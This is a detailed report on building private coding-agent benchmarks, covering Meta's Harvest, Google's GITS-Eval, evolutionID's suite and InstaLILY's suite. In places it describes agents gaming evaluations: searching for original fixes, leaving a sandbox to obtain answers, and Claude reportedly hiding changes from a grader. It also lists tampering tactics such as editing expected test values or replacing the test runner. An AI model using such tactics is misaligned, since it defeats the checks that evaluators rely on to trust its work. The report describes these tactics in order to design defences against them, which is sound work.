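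Freezing keeps the tool but limits it to what existed at the task's date. The agent can still search the code, read old commits and install the packages the original developer had. This preserves tasks that depend on history, such as finding which change removed a line. Jarmak's fixed copies show that freezing is practical when a tool can rebuild its index from a chosen commit. Freezing shared services is much harder. Jha and colleagues report that Meta's code search and indexes follow the latest code and can't return to an older revision, and that Meta keeps build logs only briefly.

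The base commit's date may be too late a cut-off for tickets and chat. A developer might discuss the solution with colleagues for a week before merging it, while other people's commits move the base forward. It is safer to use the time when work on the fix began. Even then, someone may have edited the ticket since, so an export of its current text can contain later information. An organisation can avoid this by saving the ticket and its discussion when a developer picks it up.

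Filtering lets a tool keep running on current data but removes results that would reveal the answer, which requires defining what counts as revealing. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) checks its task material for the exact paths of the relevant files, the patch text, the fix commit's identifier and machine-written review comments. *DistDebug-Bench* uses a guard that scans the agent's visible reasoning and its tools' inputs and outputs for the original issue number. That number had also slipped into the prompt templates of two harnesses, which shows why an evaluator should scan more than search results.

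Exact matching misses paraphrases. In the invoice example, a chat message that reads "we now add up the lines before rounding" would give away the whole solution without containing a file name, commit identifier or line of code. A filter strict enough to catch that message would probably also delete ordinary discussion of how invoices work.

Dates help identify leaks in records that have them. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding model, gives rules for judging whether an agent's use of commit history was a leak. Recovering code from before a bug appeared is legitimate. A commit made after the base commit is a leak if it cites the task's issue number and changes the same files as the reference fix. Code that matches the fix is not a leak if it already existed elsewhere in the old version.

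These rules depend on what the evaluator meant to hide. *FrogNano* classifies `git show HEAD:` followed by a file name as harmless, because it prints the file from the base commit. In Jarmak's experiment, the files on disk were deliberately incomplete so that the agent would have to use the search tools, but Claude recovered the full source with the same command.

The most defensible way to compare models on past bug fixes is to freeze the repository, code search and packages, and to remove pull-request tools, later build logs and the agent's memory. Saved ticket text can stay if employees' agents would normally see it and a person has checked that it doesn't contain the solution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly allows that explicit issue discussions may be valid material when the agent's real work includes them. Before the first run, the evaluator should use every remaining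 tool to search for the fix commit's identifier, the pull request's number and a distinctive line of the reference fix.

A team that wants to measure agents with all their live tools can use new tickets instead of old ones. It runs the agents when a ticket arrives, saves their changes, and grades them after a developer has finished the work independently. The tools don't need to be restricted because no accepted fix exists during the run. This method is slower because the team has to wait for each developer. The team also can't fairly test another model later without blocking its access to the fix, which is by then in the repository's history.

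## Meta's Harvest: tasks mined from developers' sessions in a very large codebase

Some organisations can't freeze their code and tools at a past date. Meta's developers, for example, share one very large repository, a monorepo, and many of the tools that search, build and test it work only on recent code. Jha and colleagues at Meta therefore test agents on today's code with one past change removed.

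Meta's REAP pipeline turns developers' sessions with an AI coding assistant into test tasks without manual labelling. Meta used it to build Harvest, a benchmark of 132 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the exact prompt a developer typed in a session, and hidden tests grade its work. The code is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

### Why Meta reverses a change instead of restoring an old commit

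Old source files are easy to recover, but they are of little use without tools that can build and test them. Meta distributes compilers and command-line tools through a system that deletes old versions, for example after 30 to 365 days. Builds also depend on repository-wide indexes that expire within days or weeks, and current tools may fail to regenerate them for an old commit. Company rules may forbid running outdated code against services close to production.

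With Meta's method, an evaluator who builds the invoice task in June starts from June's code and reverses only the March fix. The current compiler and indexes still work because almost all of the code is current.

If someone has since edited the same lines, the reversal can conflict with the newer edit, in which case REAP drops the task. A suite built once would keep shrinking as the code changes, so REAP periodically rebuilds it from recent sessions. That schedule leaves no time for people to check every task, as 90 engineers did for SWE-bench Verified, so the checks have to be automatic. Rebuilding also makes it harder to track progress over time, because scores from two editions are directly comparable only on the tasks they share.

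Reversal probably skews the sample towards less active parts of the codebase, since tasks from files that many people edit drop out soonest. Newer code can also reveal part of the answer. Suppose the March fix had added a helper function, `round_once`, and in May another team called it to calculate refunds. Reversing the fix removes the function but leaves the call in the refund code, where the agent can see the missing function's name and how to use it.

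### From a session to a candidate task

REAP first links a conversation to the code it produced. Meta's assistant logs when a developer accepts its code and whether that code remains in the final version. These logs link the conversation to a diff, Meta's term for a proposed change, that colleagues approved and merged. REAP excludes any diff that came from more than one conversation, because no single conversation would contain the whole request. For Harvest, Jha and colleagues also excluded every session in which the developer sent more than one prompt.

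The pipeline then reverses each remaining diff on the current code, discards those that conflict, and looks for tests. Running every test in the monorepo for every task would be impractical, so a build service estimates which tests the changed files are likely to affect, deliberately including too many rather than too few. REAP removes tests that developers have disabled, that did not pass when last run on the main version, or that are known to be flaky (they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code).

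Three filters then remove unsuitable prompts. The first removes automated messages, such as standard instructions for summarising a conversation or resolving a merge conflict. The second removes prompts that name the original diff, for reasons explained below. The third removes requests whose results can't be checked with tests. For this filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads up to 4,000 characters of the prompt, without seeing any code, and assigns it one of 17 task types. The filter keeps bug fixes, feature requests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), and removes requests for documentation, explanations of code and purely visual changes.

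The relevance filter then checks the candidate tests using an agent, also built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that reads the diff and looks up the source code of each test. The agent keeps a test if the diff modifies it, if the test runs the changed code directly or through other code, or if it sits in the same or a closely related test file. A similar name isn't enough. In the invoice example, the agent would keep a test of credit notes that calls `invoice_total` and drop a test called `invoice_email` that checks only the subject line of a message.

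The two classifiers agreed with human judgements in 87% and 86% of cases. An earlier version of the study describes some of the disagreements. In one, a developer reported a possible bug after a recent change, apparently to ask whether the new behaviour was intentional, but the classifier took the report as a request for a fix. In another, the relevance agent kept a test because it belonged to the same component as the changed code, although no chain of imports connected them.

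The relevance filter also removes some kinds of tasks more often than others. It keeps about 84% of feature requests but only about 60% of tasks that delete unused code, which rarely have a test that fails before the deletion and passes after it.

### Why an empty change can score

The last stage determines which tests really fail without the diff. In a large distributed build system, comparing one run on the old code with one run on the new code can mislabel tests as fail-to-pass.

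Suppose the machine assigned to run `invoice_email` doesn't start properly during the run on the old code, and the system records a failure. On the second run the machine works and the test passes. The test now looks like a fail-to-pass test for the rounding fix, although it has nothing to do with rounding. When an agent later attempts the task, the machine will probably work and the test will pass whatever the agent has done. If the task has no genuine fail-to-pass test, an agent that changes nothing gets full credit.

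Such accidents are common when the list of candidate tests is long. If the list has 200 unrelated tests and each has a 1% chance of failing for a temporary technical reason, an average task gets two false fail-to-pass tests. If a relevance filter leaves only five unrelated tests, the average falls to 0.05, or about one task in 20. These numbers are invented, but they show why REAP filters for relevance before it runs anything.

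Jha and colleagues also tried the stages in a different order, which left 108 tasks instead of 132. The order can affect the count because a filter may give different results for the same test. Test runs are noisy, and the relevance agent receives all the candidates for a diff together, so its decision on one may depend on which others are on the list. The higher count alone doesn't show that the tasks are better.

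REAP runs each surviving test three times on the reversed code and counts only the third result, because early runs often fail while the system is still preparing the sandbox. If the third run fails, REAP compares that run's log with known patterns of infrastructure failure, such as test runner timeouts, and drops the test if it finds a match.

The third-run rule is weaker than requiring all three runs to fail. If each run had an independent 1% chance of failing by accident, the third-run rule would admit 1% of unrelated tests, while the stricter rule would admit one in a million. Accidental failures are rarely independent, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. Still, the stricter rule would have almost no downside, because the runs take place anyway and a genuine fail-to-pass test should fail every time on the old code.

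REAP doesn't rerun the tests with the diff in place, since each test last passed on the main version, which contains the diff. However, a test that passes in Meta's regular system can still be unable to run in the evaluation sandbox. Such a test would fail in all three runs and enter the suite, where no agent could pass it.

Grading two control patches, whose correct verdicts are known in advance, would catch both kinds of error. An empty change should fail, and the reference fix should pass. Running this check some days after building the suite makes it less likely that the same temporary fault affects both the suite's construction and the check.

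### The leak that reversal left open

Reversing a diff removes its changes from the agent's working copy, but the original stays in Meta's version control system. Jha and colleagues found prompts that included the original diff's ID, such as "address the CI failure on diff D123". (CI, continuous integration, is the automatic testing of proposed changes.) An agent could look up D123 with its internal tools and read the solution. They write that they can't restrict those tools without breaking the agent's normal functions, so they removed the prompts.

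This blocks the most direct route to the answer but is not enough. At Superconductor, agents found the original pull request by searching, without needing the task to name it. An agent at Meta could likewise search recent diffs for "invoice rounding". It might also come across the corrected function by accident, because Meta's code search covers the latest version of the repository.

Jha and colleagues identify another way the solution could leak. The agent has a tool that shows uncommitted changes in its local copy of the code. If the evaluator has reversed the fix there without committing the reversal, the tool may show the solution as removed lines. If the evaluator commits the reversal first, an agent could still find those lines in the latest commit by inspecting the history.

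If the tools have to stay on, the evaluator can search their output for the original diff's number and distinctive lines of the reference fix, then discard any run where either appears.

### What the scores can distinguish

Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest solve rate, 58.2%. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's newsletter article about the study, *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for second at 57.1% and that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 42.9%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is about 20 tasks. Opus led the two tied models by fewer than two tasks, which is too few to rank it above them.

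The benchmark can also help with decisions about the harness. Meta's developers use context files to explain local conventions to agents. Adding these files raised the solve rate by 6.4 points in a basic harness but slightly lowered it in one with many more tools. A team that tested only the basic harness might have concluded that its agents always needed the files.

Harvest resembles Meta's work in ways that a public benchmark can't. Nearly half of its tasks (47.7%) are in Hack, a programming language Meta developed, and only 18.9% are in Python. Refactoring and feature requests are the most common tasks, ahead of bug fixes.

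The large share of refactoring is a reason to be cautious about the tests. Pure refactoring doesn't change a program's behaviour, so a test can go from failing to passing only if it depends on the new structure, such as the name of a new function. Like the earlier test that calls `round_once`, a test of this kind can reject a correct solution, and none of REAP's filters is designed to catch such tests.

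### Which work never becomes a task

REAP narrowed tens of thousands of diffs to 132 tasks. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than ordinary requests. Evidence from other groups suggests what such selection leaves out.

**Sessions with one prompt.** Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, examined 4,782 agent sessions in programming tools made by their employer, JetBrains. Just over half (50.9%) contained a single user message. A rule that keeps only single-prompt sessions would therefore drop about half of these sessions and more than four fifths of the user messages (all but about 2,400 of roughly 14,000).

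Requests in longer sessions are harder to turn into tasks. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built tasks from entire pieces of work, some spanning several sessions. In 87.6% of their tasks, the developer added or changed requirements after the opening message. Task descriptions that a model wrote from the opening message alone covered 49% of the requirements for work done in one session and 26% for work spread over several. Descriptions written from the full record covered 78% and 75%, respectively.

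These figures probably overstate how much is missing from Harvest's prompts. REAP keeps only sessions in which one message was enough to get usable code, so its requests are likely to be the easiest to specify. Lu and colleagues also left out changes of fewer than 100 lines, where one message is more often enough. Some of Harvest's prompts may still be incomplete because the developer had unfinished edits open that the agent could see at the time, and the benchmark doesn't restore them. Jha and colleagues plan to record such edits.

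It is less clear whether the single-prompt rule changes which model wins. Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into successive messages and gave them to four models. This roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently raise or lower solve rates. However, they wrote the messages in advance, so none responded to what the agent had done. A model that is unusually good at taking correction would gain nothing from that skill in either test.

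When an assistant fails and the developer gives up or writes the code alone, REAP has no accepted code to link to the request. Such failures are common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers chose to share. Only 59.4% of agent-written code survived into commits, and people deleted most of the rest. In a quarter of the sessions, people wrote all of the committed code themselves.

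Leaving out requests that the original assistant failed can make the suite rank that assistant above a better model. Suppose developers make 100 requests and the old assistant handles 60 of them well. Only those 60 become tasks. A new model can solve 50 of the 60 and 25 of the other 40, so it is better overall, by 75 to 60. On the suite, though, the new model scores 83%, while the old assistant could score 100% by repeating its earlier work.

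Harvest is a milder case, because developers could correct the assistant's code before merging it. No model scored close to 100%, even though an assistant had contributed accepted code to every task. Missing context, strict tests, developers' own edits and chance could all have lowered the scores.

**Code written by one assistant.** All of Harvest's sessions come from one assistant, and developers may phrase requests differently for another. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, the assistant had written every character of the merged change in about 65% of the tasks. Jha and colleagues warn that these tasks partly measure whether an agent can reproduce what it or a related model wrote. Grading by tests reduces this problem, since a different solution can also pass, but doesn't remove it if the assistant also wrote the tests, which may depend on the names and structure it tends to choose.

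An accepted change isn't always a good one, either. In 41.1% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code. A security scanner found about 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in that code as in code people wrote themselves. Developers kept more of the agent's code in those sessions than when they shared the writing, which could mean that the code suited the request better or that they checked it less carefully. Any suite mined from sessions, including Cursor's, can end up with accepted but flawed changes as reference fixes.

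Selecting a wider range of tasks makes grading harder. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, applied their method to a company's private repository and obtained 56 tasks. Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed half of the tasks and accepted every description they got to. But a model had written those descriptions, so the tasks no longer tested how an agent handles a developer's own wording.

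The tests were also new, because sessions often produce none. In the public tasks that Lu and colleagues built, 57.9% of the reference changes touched no test file. In their pipeline, one agent writes the tests, then revises them after a second agent, running on the same model, attempts the task. In a check of 30 tasks with revised tests, a different model judged whether solutions from two models were correct. For one of the two, the revised tests rejected 34% of correct solutions, down from 68% before revision, but accepted 24% of incorrect ones, up from 8%. REAP avoids writing tests by keeping only tasks that existing tests can grade, which narrows the sample.

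### Google's earlier set of internal bugs

Google also keeps its code in a monorepo, but Rondon and colleagues restored old versions of it for GITS-Eval, a set of 178 bugs from the company's internal tracker. For each bug, they returned the repository to its state before the fix and confirmed that the bug still appeared. They also limited code search to what existed before the fix, so agents couldn't use it to find the answer, which is still possible at Meta. All the fixes came from about nine weeks in the summer of 2024, so the study doesn't show how long Google's old code stays usable.

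Rondon and colleagues chose bugs with reliable tests and fixes of under 150 lines. They read the candidates and removed those whose tests required a name or text that the agent couldn't have inferred. REAP has no such step. GITS-Eval's task descriptions are bug reports, though, so the set is a weak test of how agents handle the shorter, more casual requests that developers type to an assistant.

People had reported 78 of the bugs, and automatic tools had found the other 100. Half of the automatic reports concerned memory errors, conflicts between threads and similar faults, and half concerned tests that fail when run in a certain order, usually because one test relies on something another leaves behind. An agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, tried to fix each bug 20 times. Reviewers then read the changes that passed and counted each one as valid if it did the same thing as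 the reference fix.

| Type of bug | Number of bugs | With a passing change | With a valid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by people | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Memory, threading and similar errors | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Dependence on test order | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| All automatic reports | 100 | 73% | 43% |

The gap is widest for bugs that depend on test order, because the grader ran the tests only in the order given in the report. It accepted a change that made the tests pass in that order even if they still failed in another. Running the tests in several orders would have caught some of these false accepts. The hidden tests for bugs reported by people were stricter. Of the 20 human-reported bugs with a passing change, 14 had a valid one, compared with 12 of the 34 test-order bugs with a passing change.

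These numbers may understate the rate of false accepts, because a bug counts as validly fixed if any of the 20 attempts was right, even when several wrong changes also passed. The reviewers checked only changes that had passed the tests, so their work doesn't show how many correct changes the tests rejected.

Harvest uses only tests to grade agents' work, and most of its tasks have just one or two fail-to-pass tests. REAP chooses these tests because they fail before the original diff and pass after it, so they may not cover everything the developer asked for. They may also miss damage that an agent does elsewhere in the code. A team that uses Meta's method has no time to check every task in every edition, but its developers could read a sample of the passing changes, as Google's reviewers did, to estimate how many are wrong.

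## A 256-task suite from a small company: training cutoffs, isolated machines and separate grading

Meta and Google use build systems and reviewers that few companies have to test agents on private code. In a 2026 study at evolutionID, a small company, Arjmandi built a private suite of 256 tasks and used it to test six combinations of model and harness, spending less than $3,000 on model fees. Of the tasks, 179 came from four of the company's production codebases and 77 from programming contests.

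The repository tasks and the contest problems need different protection against training contamination. The company's code is private, so a model should not have learned the fixes from the web. Contest problems are public and their solutions soon appear online, so these problems are useful only if the model's training data ends before the contest. Keeping the tests for contest problems private, as Arjmandi did, doesn't help if the model was trained on a solution.

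### A register of training cutoffs

Arjmandi recorded the date each model's training data ends in a register, and used it to decide which contest problems were new enough. The latest cutoff was January 2026, which Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 4.8. Arjmandi added a 30-day margin to the last day of that month, so the earliest eligible date was 2 March 2026. Arjmandi froze the register on 24 June, about six weeks before the first scored runs, so that nobody could move the date after seeing results.

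Using only recent problems can change a study's conclusions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared techniques for improving the quality of generated code. On HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, feeding a code checker's warnings back to the model lowered the share of correct solutions by up to 9.94 percentage points. On problems from contests held after every model's training cutoff, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Models have probably seen HumanEval+, but the strongest ones also solve nearly all of it, so contamination may not fully explain the difference.

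A register's weakness is that it relies on providers for its dates, and even a single provider can publish two dates for one model. When Opus 4.8 was new, Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguished a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from a "training data cutoff", which covers all the data used. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 these were August 2025 and January 2026. Yet the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that Sonnet 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025. An evaluator who copied that date into a register would accept problems up to five months too old. The two pages agree on Opus 4.8, so Arjmandi's date is unaffected.

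A stated cutoff may also cover only part of the training. Companies first pre-train a model on a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They often build several releases on the same pre-trained model. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) notes that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, and that its post-training could have included newer material. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing models' knowledge of events, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different training stages.

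Arjmandi's 30-day margin would cover a small error in a stated date, but not months of later post-training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends relying on the model's release date instead, because a fixed model can't have learned anything published after its release. This is safer but leaves less time to collect problems before the next model appears.

A register also goes out of date. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for all four of its current models, apparently as their knowledge cutoff. Contest problems from March to June may be in the training data of these new models, so an evaluator would have to replace those problems before testing them. The private repository tasks can stay in use as long as they remain private.

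Even a new problem may resemble many old ones. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only one, in which the test item reaches the training data. In another, the model has practised so many similar problems that it can solve a new one without the reasoning the test was meant to measure. GPT-5.5 solved all 19 contest tasks in Arjmandi's final comparison, in both harnesses. Skill, familiarity or easy problems could explain this, and the contest date isn't enough to tell which. Angulo and colleagues suggest making variants that need the same reasoning, for example with different names and numbers, and checking whether the score falls.

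### Checking that the right model answers

A register is useful only if the model that answers is the one listed in it. Providers may replace the version behind a model's name, so Arjmandi added a check that sends test requests before a run. According to Anthropic, each Claude model's full identifier now refers to one fixed version, but older models also have shorter names that point to a dated version. An evaluator should use the full identifier and record it with every result.

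Arjmandi's experience with DeepSeek V3.2 shows that the check has to use the same route as the agents' requests. The agents reached this model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosting companies, with DeepInfra fixed as the host. The check, however, used OpenRouter's default route, where "too many requests" errors twice prevented Arjmandi from restarting a halted run. If the check had passed, it would have approved a route that the agents weren't using. Arjmandi changed the check to use DeepInfra as well.

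### Marker strings and a test that Arjmandi skipped

Arjmandi also added marker strings, often called canary strings, to the suite. A marker is text that is very unlikely to occur anywhere else. Companies that train models can use it to find and remove files containing it, and evaluators can look for signs that a model has learned those files. The public benchmark BIG-bench introduced the practice, but *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that it has not spread and names four widely used benchmarks without a marker.

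*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents discriminate, describes a way to detect a 28-character marker in a model's output. A program first looks for an exact copy, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then slides a 28-character window along the text and compares each window with the marker, using the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

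similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer string

If a model reproduces the marker with one wrong character, the similarity is 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96. The second step therefore catches a marker that the model remembers imperfectly.

The meaning of a match depends on where the marker has appeared. *AgentFairBench* uses the same marker in its public repository and its private tasks, so a model that reproduces it may have learned it from the public copy. Arjmandi has kept evolutionID's markers secret, so a model reproducing one would be strong evidence that material from the suite had reached its training data.

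Arjmandi never ran this test. An August draft of the study stated that contamination was controlled, but the September revision limits the claim to what the documented cutoffs and the private origin of the code can support. Under the disclosure scheme that Angulo and colleagues propose, an evaluator can enter "unknown" and give the reason. Here the reasons would be that nobody outside the providers can verify the cutoffs, and that the marker test was possible but Arjmandi did not run it.

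If the test had found nothing, that would have been only weak evidence of secrecy, because a model may not memorise text it saw once or twice, and a fix can leak without the marker beside it. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that looks for traces of a text in a model's internal activity. For texts seen once or twice in training, it scored 54.0 and 51.9, on a scale where 50 is guessing.

A marker in the hidden tests can reveal that the tests have leaked. To reveal that a provider has trained on the runs, a marker must be in the prompt or the code that agents read, where an agent might notice it and realize that it is being tested.

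### One run, from a new machine to a verdict

Arjmandi's remaining defences keep the answer out of the agent's reach during a run. The agent's copy of the repository never includes the reference fix or the hidden tests. It may contain only ancestors of the base commit, the commits that led up to it. Jain's audit showed that later history must be removed, and a program can enforce this rule by treating any other commit as a fault, even if nobody knows what it contains. The rule has one gap, which arises when developers merged a fix, withdrew it and later merged it again. The first version could then be an ancestor of the base commit, and an agent could find it.

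A run then goes through these steps:

1. The control program starts a new virtual machine for this attempt and gives it the restricted copy of the repository.
2. The agent receives the prompt and works for up to 20 minutes.
3. The control program extracts the agent's change from outside the machine and stores it.
4. Later, a separate grading program applies the change to a clean copy of the old code in a container, adds the hidden tests and runs them.
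5. The grading program records a pass, a failure, a timeout or a change that could not be applied.

A virtual machine runs its own operating system, whereas containers on the same machine share the core of one operating system. A flaw in that shared core could let a program escape from its container, so a virtual machine is the stronger barrier. But it also uses more memory. Some agents stopped without warning in machines with 4 GiB, and Arjmandi had to double the memory for most combinations.

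Strong isolation can still fail. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models left their environment during a test that year and obtained benchmark answers from the company Hugging Face, although Angulo and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found the scorer was the target. The safest place for reference fixes and hidden tests is therefore a system with no connection to the agents' machines.

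If an agent reaches its time limit, the control program stops it but keeps its change for grading. Of the 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 passed. The August draft wrongly described reaching the limit as an automatic failure. Arjmandi now treats a correct change and a finished run as separate results, a distinction that matters to a developer who has to wait for the agent.

### Tampering that separate grading prevents

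Besides looking for answers, agents sometimes interfere with grading. Anthropic (2026) reports that during some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated grader in order to pass its checks. If the tests run on the agent's own machine after it finishes, anything the agent changed there can affect the results.

An agent that fails to fix the rounding in the invoice task could, on its own machine, change the expected total in a test from €3.43 to €3.42, replace the test program with one that always reports success, or leave a process running that edits the results. None of this would affect Arjmandi's verdict, because the grader runs in another container with its own copies of the tests and tools. The agent also can't read the hidden tests while it works, because they aren't on its machine.

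Only the agent's code change passes from its machine to the grader, so the evaluator should discard any edits to test files and test settings before grading. The submitted code runs alongside the hidden tests, so in theory it could detect them and interfere, even in a separate container. The evaluator can make this harder by requiring a recorded result for each expected test, so that code that ends the test program early doesn't count as a pass. People also need to read a sample of the changes that pass.

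Grading later also lets the evaluator repair a faulty grader and regrade the stored changes without paying for new agent runs. Arjmandi needed to repair a grader and regrade in this way.

### Two checks before a task enters the suite

Every task had to pass two checks. In the first, the grader had to accept the reference fix and reject the untouched code. The same two control patches would have caught errors in Meta's pipeline.

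The second check is meant to remove tasks with unstable tests. It repeats the grading and requires the same verdict each time, so more repetitions catch more of these tasks. If a test wrongly fails a correct fix one time in ten, two gradings of the reference fix would both pass 81% of the time, and the task would usually get into the suite. Ten gradings would all pass only 35% of the time.

Both checks apply to finished code, so they can't show whether the prompt describes the task properly. Of the 179 prompts for repository tasks, 51 (28%) needed correction, and none of those errors would have changed the result for the reference fix or the untouched code. A person, or at least a separate review step, has to compare each prompt with what the tests require.

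The checks also can't detect tests that are too strict. About 30 of the repository tasks required exact internal names, a fault OpenAI also found when it audited public benchmarks. Arjmandi didn't keep a list of the affected tasks, so the scores can no longer be recalculated without them. In a first run of the whole suite, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both failed 100 of the 256 tasks, and some of those failures may have been correct solutions with different names.

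### Failures outside the agent's control

Other errors came from the equipment and accounts. During the first run of the suite, Arjmandi's OpenAI credit ran out, and 72 GPT-5.5 runs in a row ended in an error message. The software recorded these as failures by the agent, which would have counted against GPT-5.5 on more than a quarter of the tasks. Arjmandi reclassified them as technical faults and reran the tasks.

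In the main run, the grading machine's disk filled up. The first round of grading produced 85 errors and 29 timeouts, affecting about one in seven of the 792 runs. The agents' work was intact, so Arjmandi cleared the disk and graded those 114 changes again, with no grading errors.

An evaluator can catch such problems by grading a reference fix and an untouched copy at intervals during a long session. If the reference fix suddenly fails, the grader needs checking. Testing these two controls only when a task enters the suite would miss a disk that fills up weeks later.

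### What the suite showed about harnesses

Arjmandi built the suite to test whether models solve more tasks in their own provider's harness than in deepagents, a harness that works with models from several providers. The main comparison used 80 of the 256 tasks, with two runs per task for each combination below. The intervals show how much the difference could vary with another sample of similar tasks.

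| Model and tasks | Provider's harness (%) | deepagents (%) | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 80 tasks | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 tasks | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7 | 46.7 | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2 | 60.5 | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |

Neither harness has a clear overall advantage with either model, but the intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equally good. For Opus, the small overall difference combines a loss on repository tasks with a gain on contest tasks. Arjmandi chose to split the tasks this way after seeing the results and regards the split as a reason for a new experiment. A team that maintains business software would care mainly about the repository result, which the contest tasks nearly hide in the overall score.

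The solve rates don't represent evolutionID's ordinary work, because Arjmandi chose many of the tasks to show differences between the agents. In the first run, Opus and GPT-5.5 got different results on 24 of the 256 tasks, and Arjmandi included all 24 in the final 80. This is a sensible way to look for differences on a small budget.

### What stays secret after a run

Running a private suite on a commercial model makes it less private. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider receives the prompt, the contents of each file the agent opens and the results of its commands. The hidden tests and reference fixes can stay inside the organisation, because Arjmandi's grader uses tests instead of a model.

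Keeping the reference fixes in-house doesn't stop model providers from seeing working solutions, because their models write them. In the first run, Opus solved 139 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 149, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's services each produced working answers to more than half of the suite. Those answers could be as useful for training as the reference fixes. When agents used DeepSeek through OpenRouter and DeepInfra, those two companies also handled the code.

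Some fixes may have reached a provider before the evaluation. If a developer used a coding assistant to write the original change, the assistant's provider received at least part of it. To judge how private its tasks are, an organisation should check which assistants its developers were using at the time, and under what terms.

Whether any of this enters training depends on the provider's terms and the customer's settings. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, and data that users have explicitly allowed it to train on. Its summary for Opus 5.5 lists only "user data", which may be shorter wording for the same policy. An evaluator should turn off permission for training and tell staff not to send feedback or bug reports from benchmark runs, since these could include the task. Running an open-weight model on the organisation's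 own machines avoids the problem, but most leading commercial models aren't available that way.

*Excess Separability* advises benchmark builders to set aside a random part of their items at the start, so they can later compare a model's scores on exposed and unexposed items. A company could do the same with a private suite by running half of it regularly and keeping the other half away from every provider. If a new model does much better on the regular half, those tasks may have leaked.

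A suite of this size can detect only a large leak. If evolutionID split its 179 repository tasks in half and a model solved about 50% of each half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 15 points. The first comparison would also expose the reserved half to the model's provider, so a company would need new reserved tasks before repeating the check on that provider's next model.

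## InstaLILY's suite from merged pull requests: mixed grading and the size of chance differences

Arjmandi's comparison of harnesses had wide uncertainty intervals even with 80 tasks, and several private suites are smaller. InstaLILY's *Every merged PR is a benchmark* describes a suite of 46 tasks and reports how much its scores can vary by chance. InstaLILY built the suite to test its own coding agent, Lily, using production codebases it maintains that all branched from one template. The company has a stake in Lily's results and also plans to release the software that builds such suites.

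### From a merged change to a request in business language

For each task, InstaLILY rewinds a repository to the commit before a merged change. It then describes the problem as a colleague or customer would, without file paths or hints about the original solution. For the invoice task, the request might read: "Tax on invoices with several items is sometimes a cent out. It should match the tax on the total." The agent has to find the code that calculates tax and work out why it is wrong.

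Most merged pull requests don't qualify. Eight automated checks reject large merges with no single purpose, sweeping user interface changes and minor housekeeping, and record the reason for each rejection. The untouched code must fail and the reference fix must pass, as at evolutionID.

One filter checks why a test fails on the old code. The earlier test that calls `round_once` fails there only because that function doesn't exist yet. Such a test rejects a correct fix made inside `invoice_total`, and it can also accept a wrong one. If it only imports `round_once`, an agent can pass it by adding an empty function with that name.

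InstaLILY therefore accepts a test only if the old code runs and does the wrong thing, such as returning €3.42 instead of €3.43. A test of a new feature can meet this rule by going through an existing entry point, such as the page that displays an invoice. The rule will tend to exclude changes that lack one, so the suite probably contains too little work on new internal components.

A language model writes the grading tests from the same request the agent receives. It doesn't see the agent's code, so it can't fit the tests to one agent's answer, but it may misread the request. In the study by Lu and colleagues, model-written tests rejected many correct solutions, and InstaLILY gives no error rate for its own tests.

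### Which checks can decide a score

InstaLILY uses three kinds of check and gives the kind that is hardest to fool the most power over the score. Behaviour checks run the software and can reduce a task's score to zero on their own. Conformance checks examine whether the code's structure follows the platform's rules. In the billing software, one rule might require all amounts of money to pass through a shared currency module. These checks adjust the score but can't fail a change on their own.

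For the third kind, a panel of language models judges code quality against a fixed rubric. The panel considers whether the change is in the right place, reads well and resembles the rest of the platform. It runs no tests. InstaLILY reports the panel's verdict but does not let that verdict alone decide the outcome.

Suppose one agent fixes the invoice function in tidy code that drops fractions of a cent, and another rounds correctly but copies 20 lines that it could have reused. A plain average of correctness and style could give both the same score. If a failed behaviour check sets the score to zero, the first agent gets nothing. But under this rule, a test that wrongly rejects a solution also removes any credit for quality.

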